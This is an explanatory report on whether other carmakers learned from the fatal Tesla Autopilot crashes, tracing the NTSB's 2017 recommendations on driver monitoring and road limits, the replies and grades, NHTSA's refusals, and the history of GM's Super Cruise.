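# Whether other automakers learned from Tesla Autopilot crashes

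## The Autopilot crashes and what learning from them would mean

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a set of functions that steer a car and control its speed while a human driver watches the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, chose to examine four crashes that happened between May 2016 and March 2019 in Teslas with Autopilot switched on. Three of the drivers died. The NTSB treated the weaknesses it found as industry-wide problems, and in 2017 it asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to fix them. Judging whether other companies learned from the crashes requires knowing what they built afterwards and having evidence that the crashes prompted it, since carmakers redesign their products all the time and for many reasons.

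### Level 2 and why it is hard to supervise

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Autopilot is a Level 2, or partial automation, system with two main parts. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, brakes to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead, and accelerates again once the lane clears. Lane centering uses a camera to find the lane markings and steers to keep the car between them. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) classifies either part alone as Level 1 and the two running together as Level 2.

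Under the definition in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver must still watch the surroundings, detect hazards and notice when the automation has failed. Some Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel and others are hands-free, but both require the driver to watch the road. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted enough. It does not replace the driver's supervision.

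NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of its automated-vehicle investigations, cites decades of research from several industries on how poorly humans monitor automation. The decline in their attention, usually called automation complacency, grows as the system becomes more reliable. A driver would probably stay alert in a car that wandered out of its lane every few minutes, but after hours without trouble the driver comes to expect none, and on almost every trip is right. NTSB cites research going back to Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993 that found users of consistently reliable systems may fail to respond when they have to. A better lane-centering camera therefore does not solve the problem and could make it worse. Defect investigators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, also found that most crash events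 leave a driver less than 3 seconds to notice the danger and react.

### Williston, May 7, 2016

On a Saturday afternoon, a 40-year-old man was driving his Tesla Model S east on US-27A near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone and passed underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed him. The weather was clear and the road dry, and the NTSB calculated in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. His last recorded input was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

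The car did not react either. Tesla had designed its emergency braking to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane, not a trailer crossing from the side, so the system gave no warning and did not brake. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none described an emergency-braking system, through model year 2016, that could stop for crossing traffic. Once the truck had pulled out, only an attentive driver could have prevented the crash.

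Tesla used a steering-wheel torque sensor to check whether the driver was engaged. The software treated the small turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel as evidence of engagement, and the weight of the hands was usually enough to produce it. If the sensor registered nothing for long enough, a message told the driver to hold the wheel. A chime followed, then a louder chime, then a last message, and then the car slowed to a stop in its lane. With the software in the Williston car, the first message took between 1 and 5 minutes to appear at speeds above 45 mph, and the driver could restart the sequence by touching the wheel.

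Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During that period the sensor registered torque seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. The longest stretch without any torque was nearly 6 minutes. The first message appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times. The louder chime never sounded because the driver always touched the wheel before it was due, so he was complying by the system's standard.

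Tesla has said that a very light touch does not always register, so the driver's hands may have been on the wheel for longer than 25 seconds. NTSB objected to this method of monitoring because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel reveals little about where the eyes are. A sensor that caught every touch would have the same weakness. What the driver was looking at remains unknown. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, but crash damage left their examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive.

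The road was also unsuitable for Autopilot. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads (roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps and never crosses). US-27A has a median, but it also has intersections and driveways, and earlier in the trip the driver had used Autopilot on a two-lane road with no divider. The software could tell these roads apart, since it held the car to 5 mph over the speed limit on the two-lane road and would have allowed 90 mph on US-27A, but it ran on both. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, wrote in a concurring statement that US-27A is arguably a highway, which made the manual's warning ambiguous, and that very few owners read the manual.

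In September 2017 the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. Tesla had already issued a software update in September 2016 that made the warnings come sooner and locked a driver out of the steering function for up to an hour after three of them. But above 45 mph the first warning could still take 2 or 3 minutes, and Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

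Three more crashes repeated the pattern. In January 2018, a Model S in Culver City, California, hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph after the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid it. Two months later, in Mountain View, California, a Model X steered out of its lane and accelerated into the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. He had a game open on his phone, and four days earlier he had told a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the same barrier. The March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one in Williston. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reconstructs how the car passed under the trailer of a truck crossing the road, killing the driver, who had taken no evasive action.

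### Two safeguards

The cases point to two remedies, and the NTSB asked for both in 2017 without prescribing the hardware. One is driver monitoring that detects inattention, not just idle hands, for instance with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. The other is a technical limit that keeps the system within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions the manufacturer designed it for. Using a map to limit the system to certain roads is usually called geofencing.

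Driver monitoring has to be quick as well as accurate. At Delray Beach, the driver switched on the steering function 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no torque on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. He got no warning because at 69 mph the software waited about 25 seconds before giving one, long enough for the car to travel more than 2,500 feet. Even with a better sensor, the same delay would have meant no warning before the impact. The NTSB cites a NHTSA study in which prompts after 2 seconds of disengagement kept drivers more attentive than prompts after 7 seconds.

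The road limit would have kept Autopilot from operating on the roads at Williston and Delray Beach, wherever the driver was looking. It would probably not have prevented the crashes at Culver City and Mountain View, because both happened on large highways with ramps, the kind of road Tesla intended the system for (although the lane markings at Mountain View were worn). Preventing those crashes would have required driver monitoring or a car that was better at detecting stationary obstacles.

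Tesla rejected the idea of limiting Autopilot to certain roads. It told the NTSB that operational design domains do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them, and that Autopilot was safe with or without a road divider, provided that the driver "remains attentive and ready to take control." There is some logic to this, since a Level 2 driver is by definition responsible for everything the system cannot handle, on any road. But the drivers in all four crashes did not meet Tesla's condition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had told NHTSA that such systems should enforce their own limits rather than rely on users to do it.

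Other automakers could learn from the Tesla crashes without waiting for a death in one of their own cars, because their cars had the same weakness. NTSB listed the Infiniti Q50, Mercedes-Benz S65, BMW 50i, Audi A7 and Volvo XC60 as Level 2 vehicles that also used steering-wheel torque to judge whether the driver was engaged. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the board directed its recommendations to automakers generally because it considered the problem industrywide. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that manufacturers should be able to use GPS maps to limit the roads on which the systems operate.

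### Who could make them change

The NTSB investigates crashes, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, which no company or agency has to follow. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. NHTSA has binding powers. It sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can order recalls.

NHTSA and the NTSB reached conclusions about Williston that sound contradictory, mostly because they asked different questions. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016 that covered 43,781 Teslas. Its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) described the problem as emergency braking or Autopilot that "may not function as designed," and the agency closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Eight months later, the NTSB held that the design itself had contributed to the death. Both conclusions can be right, because a torque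 sensor can work as its engineers intended and still be a poor way to tell whether someone is watching the road.

The difference mattered when the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that carmakers restrict Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA (2018) replied that it had "no current plans" to do so. It said it would act if it identified a defect trend or a system that had not performed as designed, which is the test that Autopilot had just passed. The NTSB later named the lack of such a method as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash. In March 2026, the NTSB was still recommending that NHTSA require effective driver monitoring in new cars with partial automation.

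This inaction helps in judging the other carmakers because it rules out one explanation for why they added safeguards, though quite a few others remain. No US standard required either safeguard, so a company that added one did so by choice or under some pressure other than a federal design rule.

### Four questions

Cross-firm learning means one company changes its product or practice because of another company's accident. Crediting a carmaker with it requires answering four questions.

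1. **Did the company know of the crash and its cause?** News coverage is enough for the crash. The cause is more specific, and what a company takes it to be affects what it repairs. A firm that understood Williston as a failure to detect a truck would work on its radar and cameras, while a firm that had absorbed the NTSB's findings would also look at how it monitored its own drivers.
2. **Did it change anything?** Another line in the manual should count for very little, given that the driver-assistance section of Tesla's already contained 16 warnings. The changes that matter are in the car: what the sensors measure, how soon the alerts come, where the system will switch on.
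3. **Was the crash the reason?** This takes dated evidence, such as a letter, a revised plan or an engineer's account of the decision, and it takes some consideration of what the company would have done anyway.
4. **Did the change prevent a repeat?** Having the equipment does not settle this. NTSB found overreliance again in two fatal crashes in 2024, both involving Fords with a camera that tracked the driver's gaze.

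The third question is the easiest to get wrong, because a feature that matches a recommendation may have another cause. Toyota already had an eye-tracking system in its Lexus cars when the NTSB published its Williston findings in September 2017. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the NTSB if a Lexus from the following year had roughly the kind of sensor it recommended. Regulation elsewhere can also produce changes that look like lessons from the crashes. A United Nations rule that the NTSB expected to take effect in early 2018 required lane-keeping systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds of hands-off driving. Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe followed the UN timing, while its American cars, at the speed of the Delray Beach crash, waited about 25 seconds. Tesla had the same crashes to learn from on both continents, so the rule better explains the shorter European interval.

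## The 2017 recommendations and how the manufacturers answered

On September 28, 2017, the NTSB wrote to six carmakers about the Williston crash and asked each for the same two changes. The exchange that followed is the most direct record of how other carmakers responded to a Tesla crash, because it ties named companies, on known dates, to the findings of one investigation. But it is a record of letters, in which the companies described their systems and the NTSB graded those descriptions.

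### What the NTSB asked for

In the first recommendation, H-17-41, the NTSB asked the manufacturers to build in safeguards so that drivers could use the automation only in the conditions it was designed for. In the second, H-17-42, it asked them to find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged and to alert a driver who is not. The NTSB's *New Safety Recommendations*, which collects the wording and the covering letters, does not specify either recommendation further.

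Both recommendations left the companies a lot of discretion. Under H-17-41, the manufacturer decides what conditions its system was designed for. A company that designed its lane centering for any road with clear markings could argue that it already complied if the system switched off when the markings faded. Such a system would still have run on the road at Williston. H-17-42 called for more effective sensing, but set no limit on how long a driver could look away from the road and no test that a sensor had to pass. This restraint is reasonable for an agency that investigates crashes and does not write engineering standards, but it made it hard to tell afterwards whether a company had done enough.

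The NTSB attached the Williston report to each letter and requested a reply within 90 days, by late December 2017. It asked what the company had done or planned to do.

The NTSB also tried to reach the rest of the industry through two trade associations, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the Association of Global Automakers. In H-17-43, it asked them to notify their members of the importance of limiting these systems to the conditions they were designed for. It did not ask them to pass on anything about driver monitoring, so a carmaker outside the six would have heard, at most, about the operating limits through this channel. The NTSB lists H-17-43 as closed on September 15, 2024, but gives no grade or account of what the associations did.

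### Who received the letters

The NTSB addressed the letters to Tesla, to the American subsidiaries of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz, and to Volvo Group North America. Apart from Tesla, the recipients appear to be the makers of the five Level 2 cars with steering-wheel torque sensing that the NTSB had listed (Audi belongs to Volkswagen and Infiniti to Nissan).

Volvo is the exception. The NTSB seems to have written to the wrong Volvo. It sent its letter to the vice president for regulatory affairs at Volvo Group, which makes trucks, buses and construction equipment. Volvo Cars, which makes the XC60 on the NTSB's list, has been a separate company since 1999. More than three years after sending the letter, the NTSB still named the Group in its list of open recommendations. In the same list, it graded Volvo's response as acceptable, so one of the two companies presumably replied,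 but the list does not show which.

Two large American carmakers were not among the six. The NTSB explained in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that Ford was not included because it made no Level 2 cars at the time. The 2017 letters contain no reason for leaving out General Motors. Most likely, GM was left out because it was only then bringing its first Level 2 system, Super Cruise, to market, and because Super Cruise watched the driver with a camera, whereas the NTSB later described the six as companies whose Level 2 cars inferred driver engagement only from steering-wheel torque.

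### The replies and Tesla's silence

Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication, reported that Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had told the NTSB how their systems ensured that drivers stayed engaged, and that the agency deemed these responses acceptable. This wording suggests that the companies were explaining systems they already had, in which case the letters may not have led to any redesign.

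The 90-day deadline gave a carmaker enough time to describe its driver monitoring or announce a plan to improve it, but hardly enough to design, test and install a new camera. Any new hardware mentioned in a prompt reply was therefore probably in development before the letter arrived. The letters might still have sped up a project or saved one from cancellation, and a later reply could have described work that began after the letter arrived.

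In February 2021, the NTSB rated the responses of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo acceptable on both recommendations and Tesla's unacceptable on both. The grades appear in a list attached to its comments on a NHTSA proposal about automated driving (NTSB, 2021). The list contains only the grades, so it does not show how much the five acceptable replies differed or which companies had promised anything new.

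Tesla had not replied by February 2020, when NTSB spokesman Chris O'Neil told Claims Journal that the company had not formally corresponded with the officials who track the recommendations. He said most recipients respond within 90 days. A month later, the NTSB repeated both recommendations to the manufacturers in its report on the Mountain View crash.

The dispute became more public in October 2021, when Tesla was letting owners request a trial version of "Full Self-Driving," its more ambitious driver-assistance software. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. According to Claims Journal (2021), she criticized Tesla for expanding its software before it had dealt with "the very design shortcomings" involved in the fatal crashes in Florida and California. Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, reported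 her complaint that Tesla had still not responded to the recommendations after four years. Homendy also contrasted Tesla with the other carmakers, which had answered quickly, according to Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*

Tesla never put its position in a formal reply, but it held that the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system. The NTSB objected that SAE's own guidance treats the domain of a Level 2 system as limited. Neither Tesla's silence nor BMW's prompt, courteous reply is good evidence of whether the company made changes. Tesla had updated its warnings a year before the letters went out.

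### What "Open—Acceptable Response" certifies

The NTSB gave the five other carmakers the label "Open—Acceptable Response." Judging by how the agency uses it, "open" means that the NTSB considers the matter unfinished, and "acceptable response" means that the NTSB is satisfied with what the recipient has told it so far. A recipient that completes the work can receive "Closed—Acceptable Action." Other labels cover recipients that have not yet answered, have refused, or have persuaded the NTSB to reconsider.

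The NTSB can grade a response as acceptable before the work it asked for is finished. In 2020, it asked NHTSA for a performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA replied that it would continue its research and consider possible actions later, and the NTSB graded this an acceptable response in 2021. There was still no standard in March 2026, but the NTSB closed the request as "Acceptable Action/Superseded," citing the research that NHTSA was still doing.

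The NTSB does not grade every response acceptable. When it asked NHTSA for a way to verify carmakers' road limits, NHTSA answered in 2018 that it planned no further action and requested the label "Closed—Acceptable Response." The NTSB kept the recommendation open and marked the response unacceptable. The five carmakers' acceptable grades therefore mean that the NTSB read each reply and found it credible. But a company could get the same grade for describing a plan to install an eye-tracking camera as for installing one.

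In March 2026, eight and a half years after the letters, H-17-42 was still open for all six companies, meaning the NTSB had not certified that any of them had fully carried it out. The agency rated five responses acceptable and one unacceptable. It did not name the company with the unacceptable response, which is presumably still Tesla. The recommendation may remain open for the other five because none has done enough to satisfy the agency, or only because the agency has not revisited their files.

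The latest grades for H-17-41 date from February 2021. The recommendation is probably still open too, because the NTSB gives no closing date for it but notes the closure of H-17-43 right beside it.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Request | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-41 | Six carmakers | Limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for | Open in February 2021; acceptable for five, unacceptable for Tesla |
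| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | Sense driver engagement better and alert disengaged drivers | Open in March 2026; acceptable for five, unacceptable for one |
| H-17-43 | Two trade associations | Notify members of the need for limits like those in H-17-41 | Closed in September 2024 |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify those limits | Unacceptable in February 2021; still on NHTSA's open list in June 2026 |
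| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Develop a driver-monitoring standard with SAE | Closed in March 2026; acceptable, superseded |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that meets the standard | Closed in March 2026; acceptable, superseded |
| H-20-7 | SAE International | Develop the standard with NHTSA | Closed in March 2026; unacceptable, no response |

### NHTSA's refusal to verify the road limits

The NTSB relied on the companies' own accounts partly because nobody else was checking. It had tried to fix this in 2017 by asking NHTSA, in recommendation H-17-38, to develop a way to verify that Level 2 cars had the safeguards described in H-17-41. If NHTSA had agreed, the NTSB could have used a government test as evidence instead of a carmaker's letter.

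When NHTSA first refused, in February 2018, it pointed to its voluntary guidance for automated vehicles. That guidance focuses on Levels 3 to 5, which automate more of the driving than Autopilot does, although NHTSA said parts of it could apply at any level. The agency also stressed the need to teach drivers what their cars can and cannot do.

NHTSA (2020) set out a fuller case in a second letter, after the Mountain View report. It called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the technology on the market. The argument ran roughly as follows:

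- The conditions a system is designed for include speed, road type, weather, lighting and traffic, and each would need its own test.
- Level 2 systems differ widely, and manufacturers can alter them after sale with software updates.
- US manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable. NHTSA thought a standard that accommodated every system on sale would be extraordinarily hard to write, if not impossible.
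- Some safeguards get in the way of testing others. A car that runs its automation only on mapped roads will not run it on a test track, so testers could not safely try out its speed range or its behavior in difficult situations there.

The last point describes a real difficulty, since geofencing makes verification harder, but it barely affects the check that mattered most after Williston. A tester only has to drive on an excluded road and try to switch the system on to find out whether it respects a road limit. NHTSA rejected a single method that would cover every system and every condition, but the NTSB needed less than that. A method that covered only road type would have caught the problem at both Williston and Delray Beach.

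Beyond the practical objections, NHTSA wrote that Level 2 systems inherently rely on a fully attentive driver to manage the conditions around the car, and that this separates them from true automated driving. Tesla rejected road limits for much the same reason. The one carmaker that defied the NTSB on H-17-41 therefore held a view close to that of the only agency that could have ordered it to comply. In the same letter, NHTSA declined to open a defect investigation of Autopilot, saying it had not determined that one was warranted at that time.

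The NTSB countered that these systems make drivers less attentive. In its 2021 comments, it called NHTSA's reliance on its defect powers "misguided" because that meant waiting for problems to occur. The NTSB has the stronger argument, at least on roads. NHTSA's argument depended on drivers staying attentive, and the NTSB's crash reports showed drivers failing to do so. The NTSB had also warned of the problem before the man at Delray Beach died.

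NHTSA still listed H-17-38 as an open recommendation in June 2026. Its list is not fully up to date, since it also included five recommendations the NTSB had closed in March, but there is no sign that NHTSA has developed the method.

### A driver-monitoring standard that never came

H-17-42 had not defined adequate driver monitoring, so in March 2020 the NTSB tried to get a definition. In H-20-3 it asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring that would minimize disengagement, prevent automation complacency and account for foreseeable misuse. It made the matching request to SAE in H-20-7. In H-20-4 it asked NHTSA to then require every new Level 2 passenger car to meet the standards.

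NHTSA could not write the rule until the standards existed, and SAE, the engineering body asked to develop them, had no duty even to respond. At first, the prospects looked fairly good. NHTSA reported in June 2020 that two SAE committees were looking at driver-monitoring systems and planned to take up the NTSB's request, and that an NHTSA representative was working with them as a liaison.

SAE never replied to the NTSB. In a July 2025 meeting, NHTSA told NTSB investigators that SAE had shown a lack of interest in helping to develop the standards, and that NHTSA had the expertise to write them alone. This account does not include SAE's explanation. The two reports are compatible, since a committee can study a technology for years without wanting to set pass marks for it, and many of the companies that would have to meet those marks have engineers on such committees.

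NHTSA also moved slowly. In 2022 it published a roadmap for its New Car Assessment Program, which gives cars up to five stars, and listed driver monitoring among emerging technologies to consider over the next five to ten years. The NTSB responded that these systems "are far from novel technologies." The European Union has required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new car models since 2024, so by then the lack of an American standard was hard to blame on the technology.

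In March 2026 the NTSB abandoned the joint approach. It closed H-20-7 as unacceptable with no response received, and replaced the two requests to NHTSA with H-26-4, which leaves out SAE. The new recommendation is much more specific. It calls for driver monitoring that warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up over time, and that can distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also calls for alerts at intervals that minimize the time drivers spend with their eyes off the road. If the 2017 letters had contained requirements this specific, the NTSB could have compared the carmakers' replies with them point by point.

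### What the correspondence proves about learning

The strongest conclusion from the exchange is that the companies knew of the crash and its cause. Each letter came with the full report, including the finding that steering-wheel torque is a poor guide to attention. Volkswagen, BMW and Nissan wrote back about driver engagement, so they had understood the NTSB's diagnosis and were not treating Williston merely as a failure to detect a truck. The grades for Mercedes-Benz and Volvo suggest the same. The letters cannot show whether the lesson reached the people who design the cars. BMW's letter went to a vice president for government and external affairs and Nissan's to a director of government affairs, both at the companies' American arms. A good reply from these offices may have had little effect on engineers in Munich or Yokohama.

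It is much less clear whether the companies changed their cars. A company could receive an acceptable grade for a new camera, a plan for one, or a persuasive description of its old system. Five companies kept up a correspondence with an agency that had no power over them, and Tesla did not. That contrast reflects their attitudes to regulators more than the design of their cars, and it does not measure a difference in safety.

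The grades don't show why a company made a change. The replies could be valuable evidence on whether Williston was the reason, because they are dated and refer directly to the crash. A reply would be most useful if the company wrote that it had introduced a camera sooner than planned or dropped a planned feature because of the NTSB's findings. Even that statement would need support from internal plans or an engineer's account, because a company replying to a safety agency has a strong incentive to present work it was already doing as compliance.

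Ford's case makes it even harder to credit the letters with changing manufacturers' designs. Ford never received one, yet it later included camera monitoring and geofencing in its hands-free system, and the NTSB observed that these features addressed its recommendations to other manufacturers. Ford could have read the published report, copied a competitor, or reached the same design independently. A similar change at BMW or Nissan could also have had any of these causes, even though both companies received letters.

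The correspondence does not show whether the changes prevented similar crashes. The NTSB assessed the manufacturers' descriptions without a performance standard, and NHTSA declined to create a test of the safeguards themselves.

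## Whether GM's Super Cruise was a response to Tesla's crashes

General Motors received none of the NTSB's 2017 letters, but that same autumn it began selling a luxury sedan, the Cadillac CT6, with both of the safeguards the NTSB recommended in them. The car's Super Cruise system, a hands-free form of Level 2, monitored the driver with a camera and could be switched on only on mapped highways. It went on sale about a year and a half after the Williston crash, but GM was planning for inattentive drivers and freeway-only use about three years before the crash, so Williston can at most have influenced how strictly GM carried out those plans.

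### How the 2017 system worked

To start Super Cruise, a driver had to be on an approved highway with the car centered in its lane. An icon on the instrument panel showed that the system was available, the driver pressed a button, and a light bar on the steering wheel turned green as the signal to let go. The car then steered, braked and kept its distance at up to 85 mph. It did not change lanes. Jalopnik's *Cadillac's Super Cruise Makes The Self-Driving Future Seem Possible*, a road test from around the launch, describes how the driver steered into the next lane while the bar showed blue, and the system resumed once the car was centered there. (The reviewer also got a preproduction car to accept a set speed of 105 mph, which Cadillac attributed to a glitch.)

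Super Cruise monitored the driver with a small camera on top of the steering column. Infrared emitters lit the driver's face, and GM claimed that the light got through 99 percent of sunglasses, according to Amend (2017), in *Cadillac Super Cruise Superb Step Toward Autonomy*. Accounts differ on what the camera measured. GM's April 2017 announcement mentioned only head position, which the software used to work out where the driver was looking, according to Automotive Fleet's *Cadillac CT6 Adds Tech for Hands-Free Highway Driving* (2017). Amend wrote that the camera tracked the head and eyes. The Drive, a car website, listed the position of the face, the movement of the eyelids and the focal point of the pupils. The software probably relied mainly on the head and used the eyes to refine the result. The camera came much closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor does, though a driver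 can face the road and still be thinking about something else.

The Drive's tester could look away for just under five seconds before the wheel flashed. If the driver did not look back at the road, the warnings escalated. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, described a flashing green light bar, then a visual warning on the dashboard, seat vibrations and warning sounds. Heeps, in a trade-magazine account, counted three stages, after which Super Cruise shut off if the driver did not take control. According to SlashGear's *Cadillac Super Cruise First Drive*, the last warning was a loud, spoken "Please take control," and the car applied its brakes. If the driver still did nothing, the car stopped and connected to an operator at OnStar, GM's in-car assistance service, who could send help.

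Five seconds was far shorter than the minutes Autopilot could still allow, but most crash events leave a driver less time than that to react. A car at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet in five seconds.

The road limit depended on a map. GM scanned about 160,000 miles of highway in the United States and Canada with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and stored the resulting three-dimensional map in each car. The car carried no lidar, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Cadillac Adds Level 2 Highway Autonomy With Super Cruise*. Instead, the car compared its GPS position with the map and let the driver use Super Cruise only on divided highways with on-ramps and off-ramps. This restriction would have prevented drivers from using the system on the road at Williston.

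The map also helped the car drive. Barry Walkup, the chief engineer of Super Cruise, told Consumer Reports that radar and cameras reached only about 150 meters ahead, while the map extended to 2,500 meters. GM therefore had a reason to build the map even if it had never intended to restrict where people used the system.

### A delay that came before the crash

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | GM is already taking part in a federal study of driver attention under partial automation |
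| 2012 | GM reveals Super Cruise |
| June 2013 | GM's head of Super Cruise research describes distracted test drivers |
| September 2014 | GM promises Super Cruise for 2016 |
| October 2015 | Tesla releases Autopilot |
| January 2016 | GM postpones Super Cruise to 2017 |
| March 2016 | GM asks NHTSA about automatic hazard lights |
| May 2016 | The Williston crash |
| July 2016 | GM executives discuss map limits and driver monitoring |
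| November 2016 | NHTSA answers GM's question |
| April 2017 | GM publishes the design |
| September 2017 | The NTSB adopts its Williston report and writes to six other companies |
| Autumn 2017 | Super Cruise goes on sale |

GM announced in January 2016, almost four months before the Williston crash, that the launch would slip from 2016 to 2017, so the crash did not cause the delay. Smith (2014), in *GM to offer automated driving technology in 2016, Barra says*, reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had promised the system for a new 2017-model Cadillac. Digital Trends' *General Motors is delaying its semiautonomous driving technology* quotes the company's statement on the delay, which said that "getting the technology right and doing it safely is most important." Mark Reuss, GM's product chief, said more bluntly, "It will come out when it is ready," in remarks that Autoblog (2016)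 repeated.

Some journalists thought GM delayed Super Cruise because of Tesla. Davies (2016), in *Cadillac delays CT6 Super Cruise to avoid Tesla controversy [Updated]*, gave that motive in his headline, but the GM statements in his article do not mention Tesla. He was referring to the misuse of Autopilot. Some owners had driven too fast with it or left the driver's seat, and Tesla had restricted the system that same week.

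GM later gave a technical explanation. Lyndon Lie, chief engineer of the CT6, said in WardsAuto's *Cadillac Plans to Steer Clear of Driverless Cars* that the team had to rethink how the system handled highway intersections, bridges and tunnels, and "make it safer." This fits the finished car, in which, according to Amend, Super Cruise could stay on for up to 0.6 miles inside a tunnel by estimating its position from its own movement. It also fits the project's history, because GM had already missed an earlier target two years before Autopilot existed. *AUVSI Driverless Car Summit Part 2* (2013), an attendee's blog post about an industry conference, reports that GM had announced Super Cruise for its 2015 Cadillacs and then pushed it back to later in the decade.

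There is also little sign that GM delayed Super Cruise a second time after the Williston crash. In July 2016, Barra declined to give a specific date, but GM officials told The Detroit Bureau, an automotive news site, that they still expected to launch in 2017. GM did launch it that year. The crash could still have delayed the launch by a few months within 2017, since the January announcement had not named a month.

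### GM's question about hazard lights

On March 18, 2016, seven weeks before the Williston crash, GM wrote to NHTSA to confirm that Super Cruise could legally switch on the hazard lights by itself after stopping the car. The question arose because the federal lighting standard describes hazard lights as something the driver controls.

NHTSA's reply, *Interpretation ID* (2016), summarizes GM's letter and so gives a dated description of the design before the crash. Super Cruise would work in "certain freeway environments," and the driver would have to stay attentive and supervise it at all times. If the driver was "unable or unwilling" to take the wheel, the car could come slowly to a stop in or near the roadway and hold its brakes. The word "unwilling" means GM was already planning for a healthy driver who ignored the car's requests, as well as for one who had fallen ill. The summary does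 not mention a camera or a map, so the dates for those have to come from other sources.

NHTSA answered on November 18, 2016. It had previously accepted automatic hazard lights only after a crash, when their meaning was clear, and it decided that a car stopped after its driver failed to respond was similar enough to allow them. But it warned that a system that stops a car in a traffic lane might, depending on the circumstances, contain a safety-related defect, and federal law requires a recall for such defects. The agency urged GM to make sure that Super Cruise would not create such a risk.

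GM kept the automatic stop. It presumably had few alternatives, since a car that could not change lanes by itself could hardly steer from an inner lane to the shoulder. NHTSA was still investigating Autopilot when it wrote this reply, but it did not mention the Williston crash or ask GM to monitor drivers or limit the roads where the system could be used. The exchange is good evidence of what GM had planned by March 2016, but it gives no sign that NHTSA passed on a lesson from Tesla.

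### What GM already knew about inattentive drivers

By the time of the crash, GM had been studying the problem for more than six years. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Exploratory Advanced Research Program Fact Sheet* (2009) describes a three-year project in which GM and the parts supplier Delphi would test drivers using adaptive cruise control together with lane centering. The agency expected that drivers might rely on such systems too much or use them in situations they weren't designed for. Nearly eight years later, the NTSB identified the same two problems in the Williston crash.

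The experiments confirmed the first concern. Dingus, in *Human Factors Studies of Next-generation Vehicular Technology*, reported that drivers spent on average 33 percent more time looking away from the road when the car steered and controlled its speed than when they used adaptive cruise control alone. Their excessively long glances away lasted 27 percent longer, and they were more willing to text, read or watch DVDs. *Human Factors Issues Associated with Limited Ability Autonomous Driving Systems* (2013), a conference paper from the research, concluded that drivers would probably take such risks with a simple but reliable system that did not monitor them or restrict their behavior.

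GM saw the same thing on its own test track. Jeremy Salinger, who led research and development for Super Cruise, described the tests at the June 2013 conference. According to the blog post, GM had not told its subjects what they were forbidden to do, and they quickly began texting, reading and "fiddling around in the back." Salinger said GM was planning countermeasures but would not say which. The blogger listed a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head as one known option, and guessed that GM had delayed the product because it lacked a good solution. This is one attendee's account, and drivers who had been warned might have behaved better, although some Tesla owners climbed out of the driver's seat despite receiving warnings.

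GM's work also contributed to the evidence that regulators used. A later NHTSA study of partial automation thanked Salinger and another GM researcher, Charles Green, for their advice. Dingus's slides show that the researchers tested warning prompts in a Cadillac on GM's proving ground. This appears to be the study of prompt timing that the NTSB cited after Delray Beach. So some of what the NTSB told the industry about driver monitoring probably came from research in a GM car.

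GM was measuring where drivers looked well before Tesla released Autopilot. *GM's Research Driving Simulator Puts Super Cruise Through Its Paces* (Automotive Fleet, April 2014) reported that the Super Cruise team was recording drivers' eye glances in a simulator. *Seeing Machines teams with TK Holdings on driver-monitoring* (ITS International, September 2014) reported that the supplier Takata had won a contract, "said to be with General Motors," for a mass-produced system to warn inattentive drivers. Takata and Seeing Machines, an Australian eye-tracking company, had already worked on the technology for two years. The wording leaves open whether the customer was GM, but the report is consistent with the camera that GM eventually sold.

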